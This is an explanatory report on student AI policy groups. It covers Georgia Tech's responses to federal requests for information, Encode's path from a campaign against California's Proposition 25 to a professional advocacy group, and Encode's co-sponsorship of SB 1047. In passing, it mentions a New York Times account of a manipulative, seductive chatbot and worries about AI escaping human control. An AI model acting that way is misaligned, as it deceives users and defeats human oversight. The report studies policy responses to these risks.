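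### Answering the government's questions

A request for information is a public notice in which a government body asks for advice before writing a plan or rule. Anyone can answer, including students. The Georgia Tech group answered two in 2025.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the first request in February, for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Each respondent could send one document of at most 15 pages, according to CAIDP's guide for commenters, *Request for Information* (2025). The deadline was March 15. Just Security, a law and policy site, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several think tanks among the respondents, so the students were competing with professionals for attention.

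The second request concerned a new federal strategy for AI research over the next three to five years. It was open from April 29 to May 29, when many American students have exams or have gone home. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on computing, published 333 responses in *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. Officials also planned to consider responses to the first request, on the Action Plan.

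*Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* describes the students' part in this. The organisers put out a call for researchers and chose about 12 members, who spent about three weeks in "panicked meetings and writing". It was the first time the group had directly involved public policy students and faculty, who went on to form its governance working group. The organisers recommend such responses to other groups as a cheap way to involve people on campus and produce a document that later governance work can refer to.

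Both this project and the George Washington fellowship began with about a dozen students, but the Georgia Tech students finished what they set out to write. This may be partly because they shared the work, had a fixed deadline and had to keep going for only three weeks. However, the organisers had picked them from a larger pool of volunteers, so they may simply have been keener.

Nothing so far shows that officials used what they wrote. The organisers don't claim it, and when Georgia Tech listed the responses among the group's past projects in 2026, it didn't mention any result. Officials may still have used them, since this kind of influence is hard to trace. AI 2030's *Request for Information* (2025), another group's response on the Action Plan, carries a notice allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution". If officials had borrowed a student's idea on the same terms,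 nobody outside the office would know.

A similar passage in the final plan wouldn't prove the students' influence either, since dozens of respondents may have asked for the same thing. Someone would have to find a proposal that the students made and few or no other respondents did, then look for it in the plan. This is possible for the research strategy because the responses are public. Until someone does it, the only effect the group can point to is the working group it gained on its own campus.

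### Meetings with officials and a crisis exercise

At a February 2025 event, the Georgia Tech group and teams from other universities showed congressional staff some weaknesses of current AI models (Center for AI Policy, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, 2025).

Students can also ask legislators for a meeting. Most students at Brown University's summer school on AI policy attend about four meetings while they are in Washington, according to the university's *AI Policy Summer School seeks to build pipeline of AI experts*. They write to their own representatives, who usually agree, and sometimes to legislators with a particular interest in AI. The students learn how an office works and what its staff want to know. But politicians have good reasons to meet constituents whatever they think of the proposal, so the number of meetings is weak evidence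 of influence.

A tabletop exercise is a game in which people play governments and companies during an invented crisis. The Georgia Tech group designed one with the university's Model UN club, and in April 2025 the students ran it for faculty. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* (2025) describes a half-day workshop in which players received a stream of fake press releases and intelligence reports about rapid progress in AI and had to agree on a response. One fake World Health Organization document reported that AI-enabled pathogens were spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China closed the borders and reimposed lockdowns, which damaged the world economy in the game.

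In one afternoon's simulation, one academic in Atlanta showed how they thought China might react. The student who directed it said this told them a lot about how unprepared countries might react, but exercises like this are better for making people think through a problem than for predicting what governments will do. The organisers adapted the simulation from a more technical one by AI Futures, a forecasting group. They found it was one of the few activities that attracted senior faculty, "even if they thought the game conditions were ridiculous". Georgia Tech's article is more flattering, but it quotes two of the organisers and an undergraduate researcher, and none of the faculty who played.

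### How many students stay?

Practical projects depend on students who stay involved after an introductory course. Georgia Tech's organisers received more than 160 applications for their course in 2024-25 and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight people, or 96 to 128 participants. They estimate that fewer than 20% became engaged members, which is at most about 25 people. They call the course a technical fellowship, although it includes some policy, so retention might differ in a course aimed at policy students.

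The same organisers estimate that over 90% of their engaged members and organisers had taken the course. They describe it as "high recall and low precision", meaning that it catches nearly everyone who will become active, along with many who won't. But if the course is the usual way into the group, most active members will have taken it even if it changed nobody's mind. The course may also have been useful to the other 80%. A future patent lawyer, for example, may use some of what they learned in six weeks on AI safety, even if they never came back to the group.

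By summer 2025 the organisers planned to put less effort into attracting undergraduates and more into attracting graduate students. They thought a good first-year student needs at least two years to gain enough technical skill for industry, while most graduate students need only to redirect their research. This reasoning applies only partly to policy work, because a first-year law student can draft a response to a consultation.

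### What the numbers can and cannot show

Nearly everything known about these activities comes from the people who ran them. Outside reviewers have judged some of the technical work. Georgia Tech reported that members of the group there published 13 papers in two years at leading research conferences, which reject papers their reviewers find weak. Memos on a group's own website and letters to a government office don't get this kind of review.

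Five completions out of 12 is 42%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 68%. Another run with similar students could easily have had a much higher or lower completion rate. Completion is also an imperfect measure of learning, since a fellow who left after six workshops may have learned more than one who rushed out a memo in the last week.

The figure, the absences and the late drafts together suggest that the fellowship required more than most of these volunteers were willing to give that spring. They don't show whether a reading group would have served the students better, because the founder didn't run one. Students may drop out of reading groups just as readily, and an organiser is less likely to notice when no memo is due.

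The founder acknowledges that the survey scores have a different weakness, because people who disliked the group and left were unlikely to fill in a form at the end of the semester. Most of the roughly 50 visitors could have been bored even though those who stayed gave an average score of 8.7.

His most important claim is that at least three members are now heading for careers in AI safety or policy who otherwise wouldn't be. He knew the members well, which gives his opinion some weight, and he admits that some of them would have done well without him. But these were still plans in May, and they may not lead to careers. Three members also reported finding technology policy roles, though they may not be the same three.

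It is hard to know what students would have done without the group. Those who attend talks on AI policy careers, at a university that sends many people into government, are already more likely than most to enter the field. A student who had applied to several think tanks before the group existed might later be offered a job on AI. Her new job title wouldn't show whether the group had changed her interests, improved her interview or made no difference. The same problem arises outside policy. In the discussion below *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an organiser estimated that more than 95% of the new undergraduates who want to do research with their group have already had some exposure to technical research.

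The group's value depends heavily on whether the founder's figure of three careers is right. Three careers for a few thousand dollars and about 500 hours of unpaid work would be very cheap compared with what IAPS pays a single fellow, and even one would be a good return. If the true number is zero, the members still had a pleasant semester and made some friends. Three of the main organisers, including the founder, left at the end of the semester. He had already chosen a successor, but wrote that the effort would probably not have been worth it if the group died soon afterwards.

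### A feasible test

Popular courses such as AISST's already turn people away, and those people could serve as a comparison group. If the organisers rank applications, people just above and just below the cutoff are probably much alike, so comparing them would show the course's effect much more reliably than comparing all participants with all other students. Better still, organisers could draw lots among the borderline applicants. This would not reduce the number of places, and it would remove any remaining difference in how promising the two groups looked.

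Before the admissions decision, every applicant would fill in a short form covering their career plans, experience and any applications already under way. Two years later, someone who doesn't know who was admitted would check what all the applicants are doing, using public profiles and a brief email. Relying on the email alone would be risky because rejected applicants have little reason to answer.

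The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose that 10% of borderline applicants would enter AI policy anyway and that the course doubles this to 20%. Detecting the difference with reasonable confidence would take about 200 people in each group. If one round at one university yields ten borderline students who get in and ten who don't, that means 20 rounds, for example at five universities over four semesters. No single group can do this, but Kairos supports organisers at many universities and could ask them to use the same form. George Washington's fellowship, which had 12 sign-ups, would have been too small to contribute usefully.

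Professional programmes have more applicants. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports over 3,700 applications for a fellowship in which people develop their own policy ideas. With a pool that large, it would be easy to compare fellows with rejected applicants who closely resemble them, though a small class of fellows would still make the result imprecise. The comparison would also provide little evidence about beginners who join a campus reading group for dinner and discussion.

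Some rejected students would take BlueDot's free course instead, so the study would measure what a campus course adds beyond the alternatives. Funders need to know this when deciding whether to pay for one. A quicker version could test students' knowledge at the end of the semester, with questions such as what a token is. Around 65 people in each group would be enough to detect a fairly large difference in scores.

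## How did Encode grow from a student volunteer network into a professional advocacy group?

Sneha Revanur, a 15-year-old in San Jose, started Encode Justice in July 2020 to defeat a California ballot measure. The group outlasted the campaign and grew into an international network of student volunteers. By summer 2026, it had shortened its name to Encode and had a professional staff that included no students.

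### The campaign against Proposition 25

Under cash bail, defendants who can't pay stay in jail until trial. A 2018 California law, SB 10, was meant to end this. Bail companies, which stood to lose their business, campaigned to stall the law until voters could decide on it, according to Vice's *California bill would mandate crime prediction algorithms instead of cash bail*. The law went to voters as Proposition 25.

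Courts would have replaced bail with a scoring tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss trial or be arrested again, according to *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) by the privacy organisation EPIC. The tool uses facts such as age and arrest history to rate the defendant as low, medium or high risk, and a judge considers the rating when deciding whether to release them. Most people arrested for minor offences would have gone home within 12 hours, according to VentureBeat's *The unavoidable glaring problem with California's Prop 25*, so the scores would have mattered most in serious cases.

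Suppose two 20-year-olds both carry drugs, but police patrol only one man's neighbourhood, and he has two arrests while the other has none. A formula based on arrests gives him a higher score, although both have behaved the same way. Checking the formula against later arrests may not reveal the mistake, because the police will probably keep arresting him more often.

Revanur had thought of algorithms as objective until she read a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into similar software. In late 2023 she told Drollette of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the software had been twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending by Black defendants as by white defendants. She feared that if California required such tools statewide, the same error would keep people in jail.

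Supporters of SB 10 also had a serious argument. Cash bail plainly favours people with money, and they hoped a formula would be more impartial. Revanur's group only had to persuade people to vote no, while some critics wanted to improve the tools. *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner et al., 2020) argued that certain proprietary formulas may violate defendants' right to due process, but also outlined ways to make such tools more accurate and accountable.

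She recruited 15 other teenagers, most of whom she knew through school. They held town halls, wrote opinion pieces, and called and texted voters, as Metz reported for CNN in *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI* (2021). In November 2020, 56% of voters rejected the measure. Encode puts the margin at 13 percentage points, far more than 16 teenagers are likely to have produced. The bail industry also opposed the measure.

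The vote also changed less than Encode's later accounts suggest. California kept cash bail, and voters only stopped the state from making risk tools compulsory. According to EFF, 49 of the state's 58 counties already used them in their bail systems. Metz added that, as far as anyone knew, the software didn't use AI.

### Chapters, workshops and members

After the vote, Revanur decided that biased algorithms were also a problem in health care, hiring and policing, and kept the group together. It grew through social media and merged with Data4Humanity, a smaller student group. By autumn 2021 a central team handled advocacy, education and policy, while local chapters organised their own members, according to Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech*. The executive team had twelve high-school pupils and three college students. The chapter coordinator, Kashyap Rajesh, was in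 his second year of high school.

The group claimed about 250 volunteers that autumn. Its membership rose quickly in 2023. Politico's *Meet the Greta Thunberg of AI* reported 600 members around the middle of the year, and SXSW's speaker biography, *Sneha Revanur*, reported 700 that summer. TIME reported 800 in September, and Encode Justice claimed nearly 900 in October. The group claimed 1,000 by May 2024 and had settled on 1,300 by late 2024. Revanur told Drollette that the group had benefited from an "explosion of interest" in AI, which fits the timing of this growth.

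All of these figures apparently came from the group, and none of the sources explains what a member had to do. The Hindu called them "active members", but students only had to fill in a form to join the North Carolina chapter. In 2024 Encode Justice also claimed to have more than 50 autonomous chapters. If all 1,000 members belonged to a chapter, the average chapter had fewer than 20 people.

EFF (2024) interviewed the leader of Encode's North Carolina chapter, a group of high-school and college students mostly from the Raleigh-Durham area. They had run a workshop on AI in policing, written a memo on their state's technology policy and collected students' accounts of surveillance at school. They had also lobbied Cary's city council to adopt a model bill on police surveillance from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the state legislature to pass a bill on social media addiction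 and young people's privacy. Their leader didn't say that either measure had passed.

School workshops reached the most people. Members gave presentations on AI's connections with policing, climate change and health care, and had spoken to over 3,000 high-school students by autumn 2021. By 2024 Encode Justice was using its own curriculum and said it had reached more than 20,000 high-school and college students. Encode also ran AI literacy workshops with Chicago Youth Centers for young people with few resources. The 20,000 figure isn't comparable with the 50 students who spend eight weeks in Harvard's policy fellowship, because one talk at a school assembly can add hundreds of people.

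### Access to the White House

Much of Encode's early advocacy concerned facial recognition. Members spoke at a public hearing in Minneapolis before the city banned its police and other departments from using the technology. In September 2021 they joined the ACLU of Massachusetts in a week of action for a state ban on facial recognition in schools. The group opposed even accurate systems, arguing that constant surveillance violates people's rights.

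Encode Justice's best-documented early influence was on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a list of principles that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in 2022. According to Revanur, the group and the office were first in contact early that year, when the office was starting to consider the project. Work stalled while the office changed leadership. Over the summer, the students contacted senators. With Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, they also published an article in The Hill urging the nominee for director to make the project a priority again.

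Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint, confirmed that the students had contributed. She told the Washington Post (*The young activists shaking up the kids' online safety debate*, 2023) that Encode Justice had brought policy issues "to life", for example by describing facial recognition cameras in school hallways and the anxiety that constant surveillance caused. Because Nelson was the official in charge, her account is better evidence than the group's own claim to have helped shape the document. But she was describing vivid examples and didn't credit the students with a particular principle. The Blueprint was also nonbinding, as Revanur herself pointed out.

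In mid-2023 Encode Justice led ten youth organisations in writing to congressional leaders and the same White House office, in a letter first reported by Politico. They asked for young people to have places on AI oversight and advisory boards. They also proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, audits of AI products and better technical knowledge in government. Revanur said that congressional offices usually sent her a staff member who worked on the judiciary or commerce and knew little about technology.

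Soon afterwards, Vice President Kamala Harris invited Revanur to a roundtable on AI with leaders of civil rights and advocacy groups. Revanur called it "a pretty significant turning point" for young people's legitimacy in the field, though it was a single meeting and the letter had sought permanent places.

### From biased systems to catastrophic risk

Revanur told Politico that her group had been somewhat sceptical about the risks of generative AI but was "pivoting" with the 2023 letter. She attributed her own change of mind to a New York Times article that February about a manipulative, seductive chatbot.

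In her 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, she emphasised her experience with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released during her first year of college. Friends had already tried, without much success, to convince her that advanced AI was dangerous. By using language models every day, she learned how wrong she had been about what AI could do. The two accounts are compatible, since the article appeared a few months after ChatGPT's release.

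She had worried since 2020 that society would gradually hand important decisions to AI. At first she thought the danger was that people would trust unreliable systems too much, as a judge might trust a biased risk score. She now thinks people underestimate AI and are unprepared for much more capable systems. An error-prone bail algorithm and a system that escapes human control both involve people giving a machine too much authority, but an accuracy test would address only the first problem.

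The new concern had appeared in Encode Justice's policy proposals by October 2023. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute asked Congress for a federal licensing system with the strictest rules for the most capable models. The institute was the nonprofit that had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have had to show that it was safe, fair and reliable, and that its benefits outweighed its risks. An independent evaluation would have covered bias and discrimination as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction.

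The two organisations rejected what they called a "false choice" between addressing documented harms and preventing future catastrophes. Licensing of this kind could in principle do both, because the government would examine a system for every kind of harm before approving it. It would also have been far stricter than the disclosure rules California adopted in SB 53 two years later.

Encode Justice's 2024 platform was still mainly about present harms. Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *AI 2030*, listed 22 demands for companies and governments to meet by 2030:

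| Subject | Demands | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and human connection | 9 | Labels on AI-generated content; limits on deepfakes; an option to avoid AI systems |
| Rights and freedoms | 4 | Independent audits for bias; ways to seek redress |
| Work and the economy | 3 | A global retraining fund; possibly a universal basic income |
| Autonomous weapons | 2 | A treaty banning fully autonomous offensive weapons |
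| International cooperation | 4 | A global AI authority; an international safety institute; national rules on training, testing and liability |

Only three or four of the platform's 22 proposals dealt mainly with catastrophic risk, but one of these was an ambitious call for a global authority to monitor the movement of large-scale computing resources and enforce central safety standards. Five authors, all aged 22 or under, wrote the platform, and its supporters ranged from Yoshua Bengio to the civil rights leader Maya Wiley. A varied coalition can more easily sign a platform this broad than a bill on frontier models. Yet in the same year, Encode put much of its effort into co-sponsoring such a bill, SB 1047.

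By 2026, Encode's emphasis had changed. The group introduces itself by warning that AI could enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty or escape human control. It still addresses present harms, and its list of recent wins includes a law against deepfake pornography. But bias in the justice system, its original cause, appears in neither the introduction nor the list.

### The new name and the new staff

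The group dropped "Justice" from its name in autumn 2024. It used "Encode" in an October press release about the death of a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot, but still signed SIIA's *Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024) as Encode Justice on November 21.

Revanur once said the original name expressed the aim of building justice into AI systems from the start. The word "justice" suited a campaign about bail and racial bias better than one about bioweapons. It may also have put off some conservatives, whose support Encode wanted in Congress. Both explanations are guesses, though they fit what happened next.

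Encode's description of itself in press releases changed even faster than its name. In October 2024 it called itself the "first and largest youth movement" for safe and responsible AI, with 1,300 members. One December release called it a youth-led organisation. By the end of that month, a release about AI and nuclear weapons described it as a leading voice on AI development and national security that promoted American technological leadership, with no mention of young people. The difference in audience between an armed services committee and a high-school assembly probably explains some of the change.

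The staff changed over a longer period. In 2021 volunteers did all the work, and the group mentioned a $5,000 grant to CNN. Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, who were both involved during the student period and helped write the 2024 platform, now run Encode with Revanur as co-executive directors. Billen had also served in the democracy section of the group's student advisory council.

Encode hired most of the others for their professional experience. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an allied organisation, according to Encode's *Nathan Calvin*. Encode also employs Brian McGrail, a former adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce. Its director of California policy, Seve Christian, spent seven years in the state legislature and was the lead legislative staffer for SB 53. Someone with that background knows which committee can block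 a bill and whom to call beforehand, which a student volunteer has little time to learn before graduating.

| | Autumn 2021 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listed as leaders or staff | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Students among them | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Lawyers among them | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In March 2026, Encode still listed three students: Revanur, in her last year at Stanford; Rajesh, by then at Cornell; and Adrian Klaits, who had helped lead the group's advocacy in high school and was now at the University of Virginia. By July, Revanur had finished at Stanford, and Encode no longer listed Rajesh or Klaits.

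### What became of the chapters?

The chapters seem to have faded gradually. In November 2025, Encode's *Our Chapters* still offered a map with volunteer forms and claimed 1,300 students. But the membership figure was a year old, and the French chapter's featured work was a 2023 submission to an international process. Encode may simply have stopped updating the page. By August 2026, its home page no longer mentioned chapters and described the organisation as "a small advocacy team", and Rajesh, who had built and expanded the chapter programme, was no longer on the staff list. Some chapters may have continued on their own, since they were supposed to be autonomous.

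The shift to frontier models had also left the student chapters with less to do. Chapters can lobby city councils, which can ban facial recognition but don't decide how OpenAI tests its models. Laws on frontier models come from state capitals and Washington, often after months of negotiation over definitions. This work suits a few full-time experts better than 50 groups of students.

Revanur gave a simpler reason in 2026, saying it had been very hard to turn the efforts of unpaid high-school and college volunteers into "genuine political outcomes". Encode could get many people in a state to call their member of Congress, but the results didn't justify the effort of building and maintaining the network. Encode now brings together organisations that already have members and firm opinions, such as child-safety groups, and lets them speak for themselves.

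### Did the volunteers really achieve so little?

Her judgement mostly fits the record. The volunteers' clearest victories, on Proposition 25 and the Minneapolis ban, had many other supporters. The Blueprint had no legal force. Encode Justice also claimed to have contributed to surveillance rules in New Orleans and Seattle and to have campaigned on more than ten federal bills, but "contributed" could mean drafting a clause or only sending an email.

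The most visible successes also depended on a few leaders. Revanur and a handful of others could have met White House officials without a thousand members, although the membership may have helped them get the meeting. Nobody has shown that growing from 300 to 1,000 members let Encode change any decision it could not have changed before.

But she judges the volunteers only by political outcomes. The workshops were meant to educate students, so even a very good one wouldn't have counted. Two of Encode's three current leaders, Gandhi and Billen, also came from the volunteer network. They probably wouldn't have been hired if Encode had taken only experienced professionals from the start.

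Student campaigners elsewhere have changed the text of federal legislation. In 2023 a Senate aide told the Washington Post that youth advocates had played a key role in removing teenagers from a parental-consent requirement in the Kids Online Safety Act. Richard Blumenthal, the bill's lead sponsor, also said they had changed his perspective. These campaigners had experience of the problem that the senators lacked, but young people have no similar advantage in judging whether a frontier AI developer should audit its safety procedures.

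A before-and-after comparison would also be unfair to the volunteers because most of their work took place when few legislators cared about AI, while the professional staff arrived after ChatGPT had made it a major political subject. Encode's results would probably have improved after 2022 even if it had kept every chapter and hired nobody. To separate the effect of changing the organisation from that of growing political interest in AI, Encode would have had to keep active chapters in some states and close them in others, then compare what happened to similar bills. It didn't do this, so Revanur's conclusion rests on her experience of running both kinds of organisation. That experience is some evidence, but she also has a reason to defend her choice.

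### Is Encode still youth-led?

The 2024 platform gives its authors' ages. Revanur was 19 that May, and Gandhi and Billen were both 22, so in October 2026 she is 21 or 22 and they are 24 or 25. That is very young for the leaders of a national advocacy group, so Encode is still "youth-led" in the narrow sense of its leaders' ages.

It no longer describes the organisation as a whole. Encode doesn't give the ages of its other staff, but McGrail litigated in private practice before he joined, and Jesse Rothman, a policy adviser, directed a task force on AI and criminal justice. In 2024 every member of Encode Justice was supposedly under 25. Encode's two co-executive directors have either just turned 25 or soon will.

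Encode seems to have dropped the "youth" label. The word doesn't appear in the description of its mission or team on its August 2026 home page, although the page still lists a youth fund among its donors. It would be fairest to call Encode a professional advocacy group founded by a teenager and led by people in their twenties.

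## What did Encode do as a co-sponsor of California's SB 1047?

SB 1047 was a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and three organisations sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode, then called Encode Justice. Encode's leaders testified at four committee hearings, argued for the bill in print, and helped recruit unions and actors to support it. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

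### How sponsored bills work

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. In California that legislator is the author, and a sponsor is usually an outside group that brought the author the idea, as Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, explains. A sponsored bill usually goes through these steps:

1. The sponsor gives the author an idea or a complete draft. Lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel write the version that legislators will consider, and they also write every amendment.
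2. The author decides whether to introduce the bill, which carries the author's name and not the sponsor's.
3. The author's staff and the sponsor look for supporters, collect letters and prepare talking points. Sponsors often take the lead in testifying at hearings.
4. Opponents and committee staff ask for changes. The sponsor may help to negotiate these, but the author decides what to agree to.
5. Both houses vote, and the governor signs or vetoes the bill. The sponsor can lobby all of them but has no vote.

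Revanur told 80,000 Hours that co-sponsors "can be in the room when the details of a bill are being decided", and that Encode was there for many of the negotiations on SB 1047. A 2015 investigation by the public broadcaster KQED, *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, supports her general point about co-sponsors. In it, a former lobbyist described a sponsor as "a partner along the way" who may draft the bill and lobby for it.

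A sponsor takes part only because the bill's author allows it. Legislative aides gave KQED several different definitions of sponsorship, and neither house had rules on disclosing what a sponsor had done. Senator Jerry Hill told KQED that he made the decisions on his own bills, including one that began with a meeting of airline lobbyists in his office. Micheli (2019), who defends the practice in *Sponsored Bills*, also insists that the author stays in charge. Revanur said that many decisions on SB 1047 depended on Wiener.

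Sponsorship is also common. *Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger, 2022) found that 40% of the bills introduced in California between 1993 and 2014 listed an outside sponsor, as did over 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills were more likely to pass than similar bills without a sponsor, perhaps partly because organisations choose bills that already have a good chance. Encode's position therefore gave it real access, but hundreds of other organisations have had the same access, including the trade associations that opposed SB 1047.

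### What the final bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise with inflation.

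If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a company that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 139 million chip-hours, which cost $278 million. The bill would have covered this model. If the price falls to $1 an hour, a second company that uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations needs 83 million chip-hours and pays $83 million. Its model would have been exempt despite exceeding the computing threshold.

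The purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which had four parts:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would have committed a serious crime;
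- other harms of comparable severity.

Under SB 1047, a model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. A developer wouldn't have been responsible just because its model repeated information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill didn't say how many deaths or injuries counted as mass casualties, but SB 53 later set a number.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. It also needed a written safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm, how it would handle later modifications to the model, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the full one to the state attorney general on request.

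Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It couldn't release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It had to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours.

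The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation for reporting violations to the attorney general or the labour commissioner. The protection applied only at developers of covered models and their contractors, but employees there could also warn about smaller models. An engineer at the first company above would have been protected for reporting that one of its small models might help someone make a biological weapon. An engineer at the second company would have had no such protection if the $83 million model was its largest.

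The attorney general could sue over any violation, but the largest fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Those fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for a repeat violation. For the $278 million model, that meant about $28 million for a first violation and $83 million for a repeat. Courts could also award damages, which had no such limit.

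The bill also required large data centres to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve new thresholds, and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford their own.

### From February to September 2024

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | |
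| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee; Revanur testifies | Passed |
| April 23 | A second Senate committee; Sunny Gandhi testifies for Encode | Passed |
| May 6 | Senate Appropriations Committee sets the bill aside to consider its cost | 7–0 |
| May 16 | The same committee releases it | Passed |
| May 21 | Full Senate | Passed |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee; Revanur testifies | Passed with amendments; three members didn't vote |
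| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee; Gandhi testifies | Passed |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Passed |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| September 9 | The bill reaches the governor | |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it | |

The committee dates come from LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* and LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, and the final votes from Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. All four legislators listed as authors were Democrats, but the 48 Assembly members who voted for the bill included at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis. The legislature didn't override Newsom's veto, which would have taken two-thirds of each house. The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes, but its Assembly total was six short of the 54 needed.

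Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, and the final version differed considerably from the one Revanur first testified for. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the April hearing, describes the earlier version. That version had no $100 million threshold, and it covered both models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models likely to perform as well as those. Before training, a developer would have had to certify under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, or follow stricter rules. A new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department would have overseen these requirements.

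By August, amendments had removed the perjury clause and the new division, and developers had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. Fines were now a percentage of the cost of computing power, rather than of all development costs except labour. But the audit requirement had become stricter, changing from audits "as appropriate" in the spring to an independent audit every year by the summer.

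The audit requirement probably came from the Future of Life Institute, which wasn't a sponsor. The institute had written to the committee that large companies "should not be grading their own homework" and proposed compulsory independent audits. Committee staff quoted the letter and suggested that Wiener consider the idea. There is no comparable evidence that Encode was responsible for a particular clause of SB 1047. It may well have been, since it took part in private negotiations, but sponsorship alone doesn't show it.

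### Encode's part in the campaign

The three sponsors made different arguments for the bill in April. The Center for AI Safety emphasised warnings from scientists, including a 2023 statement it had organised on the risk of human extinction. Economic Security California Action was worried about Amazon, Google and Microsoft's control of computing power and large models. It supported a section that required transparent prices and banned price discrimination, but the final bill left that section out. The final bill kept CalCompute, but only if the legislature funded it.

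In its letter, Encode explained the bill's safeguards, from testing before release to monitoring afterwards. It also argued that the bill wouldn't burden small companies, because models of the size it covered would cost at least $100 million and none was yet public. That was a fair description of the market, but the March version of the bill had no cost threshold and could have covered a $20 million model if training had become cheaper. The cost threshold added later made Encode's reassurance much more accurate.

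Encode also had someone at each of the four policy hearings. A public database of legislative testimony kept by CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, lists Revanur at the hearings on April 2 and June 18. CalMatters' *Sunny Gandhi* lists those on April 23 and July 2. At the June hearing, each side was limited to two main witnesses with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), and the July rules were almost the same. Other supporters could give only their name, organisation and position. If Revanur and Gandhi were main witnesses, Encode probably had half of its side's speaking time at both Assembly hearings. That would be a sign of trust from Wiener and the other sponsors, though Encode's testimony at the two hearings would have totalled only about four minutes.

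In August, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and eight Democratic members of Congress from California publicly opposed the bill. Gandhi replied on Encode's behalf in *Setting the Record Straight* that it was surprising to see members of a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state that was trying to act.

Recruiting supporters was probably more important than any speech. Revanur said "we" did a lot of work "wrangling labour unions and Hollywood actors" and coordinating letters of support. In April, the committee listed 38 supporters besides the sponsors. They were largely AI safety organisations and technology companies, and the only recognisable union was the Iron Workers. By late September, the coalition had grown to include SEIU, which represents service workers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the food workers' union UFCW and the state labour federation.

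More than 125 people in entertainment signed a letter to Newsom on September 24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). By the day of the veto, the sponsors counted more than 180 artists. The National Organization for Women also wrote to the governor.

It is hard to tell how much of this recruitment Encode did, because Revanur's "we" could mean Encode or all three sponsors. She did work directly with one actor, writing an article supporting the bill with Jason George of *Grey's Anatomy*, who sat on SAG-AFTRA's national board. But the sponsors' joint press release on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), directed journalists who wanted to interview George or other actors to the Center for AI Safety, which suggests that the Center managed at least the publicity, and perhaps more.

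Encode's constituency was young people. The press release counts "100+ youth leaders" among the supporters, and Gandhi said the bill had "energized" them across the country, but the release doesn't name them or describe what they did. It also reports over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and over 7,000 signatures on a petition sponsored by another organisation, Accountable Tech. Without a breakdown by age or organiser, it is unclear how many of the callers were among Encode's roughly 1,000 members.

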